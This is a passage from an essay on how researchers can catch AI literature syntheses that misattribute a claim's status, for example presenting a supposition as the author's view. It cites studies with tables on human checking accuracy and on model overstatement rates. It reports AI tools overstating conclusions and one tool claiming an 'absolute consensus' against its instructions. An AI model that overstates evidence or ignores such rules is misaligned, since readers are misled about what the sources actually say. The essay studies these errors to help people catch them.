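| Benefit payments fall | Follows from the supposition | Nobody | "Suppose…" (paragraph 1) |
| Hours worked fell in two cities | Asserted | The author | "because hours worked fell" (paragraph 5) |

The last column matters most, because the sentence that states a claim often doesn't show the claim's status. There is no direct evidence that such a list reduces endorsement errors. Al Kalbani and colleagues similarly required their syntheses to label every statement and end with a ledger of claims and sources. Two expert reviewers rated the results as largely accurate but found the labels unclear, and the prompt had left at least one label undefined. One synthesis also described an "absolute consensus", although the prompt had forbidden the tools to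 call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. So the labels need definitions, and someone has to check how the tools apply them.

The researcher should then read around each quoted passage, back to the last "suppose" or "Smith holds" and forward to where the author resumes their own argument. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to judge AI answers about three articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong, and each person could consult the full article, three retrieved paragraphs or another AI's explanation.

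| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people missed many more errors after reading an AI explanation. Judging by the averages, they accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% with the full article and 19% with the paragraphs. A researcher should therefore ask the model for passages rather than an explanation of its answer.

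The retrieved paragraphs would probably be less helpful for catching endorsement errors. The software chose the paragraphs that shared the most words with the answer, so it would find "Benefit payments fall" but could easily leave out the "suppose" that makes it an assumption. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, people were more accurate with the full text than with an AI explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate with the full text than with the retrieved paragraphs, but that difference was not significant.

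Models benefit from the full text too, if they also have suitable instructions. Singha Roy and colleagues had two models write their reports again, given the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that the judge found materially overstated.

| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
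| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The third step is to ask what the author rejects. No study has tested this question on its own. Asking it should help with a reductio or an opponent's case, where the rejection may come pages after the claim. The wording should allow the answer "nothing", since otherwise the model may invent a rejection. Singha Roy and colleagues used a related idea in their scoring method, which includes an agent that searches the cited documents for anything that limits or contradicts a claim.

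The final step is to compare the summary with the list line by line. Any claim that the list marks as supposed or attributed should keep that status in the summary. Two results suggest that a second pass is worthwhile, although neither concerns suppositions. Singha Roy and colleagues gave models the evidence collected for and against their claims and asked for a revision. Scores for overall report quality rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5, but by only 0.4 and 1.1 when the models revised without that evidence. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), AI systems claimed 38 times that an existing paper nearly matched a research question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. The systems' own checks caught 21 of the 26 but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct claims. Removing every claim the systems rejected would lower the share of wrong claims from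 68% to 36%, which still leaves many for a person to find.

People with the full articles took 46 seconds per claim, so checking 40 claims at that rate would take about half an hour. But those were short articles for the general public, and Huang and colleagues say that checking a single technical claim can take hours. It makes sense to start with the claims that would change the review's conclusion if they were wrong.

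### Are hurried readers any better?

A strong model with the full text and a precise question may already do better than a busy person. GPT-5 missed fewer than 1% of LSAT logical reasoning questions, some of which ask about a claim's role in an argument. By contrast, Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of references did not support the citing authors' claims, with major errors in 11.9%. Most of those authors presumably had more time than a busy person does.

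These figures come from different tasks, so they can't settle the comparison. Even with full texts and detailed instructions, the best of Al Kalbani and colleagues' tools mistook 40% of passing mentions for substantial discussion. A fair test, which nobody seems to have run, would give people and models the same passages and ask them who holds each claim.

People also do much better when they have a specific dispute to settle. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study reached 90.9% on the hidden claims after four rounds of judging evidence from AI agents that challenged the existing labels. Part of that gain may have come simply from looking again.

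Someone who asks a current model about a single essay, "Does this author claim that a rise costs no jobs, deny it, or neither?", will probably get a better answer than they would by skimming the essay themselves. But they have to think of asking, and they have little reason to when they are reading a fluent report with 40 claims and working links.
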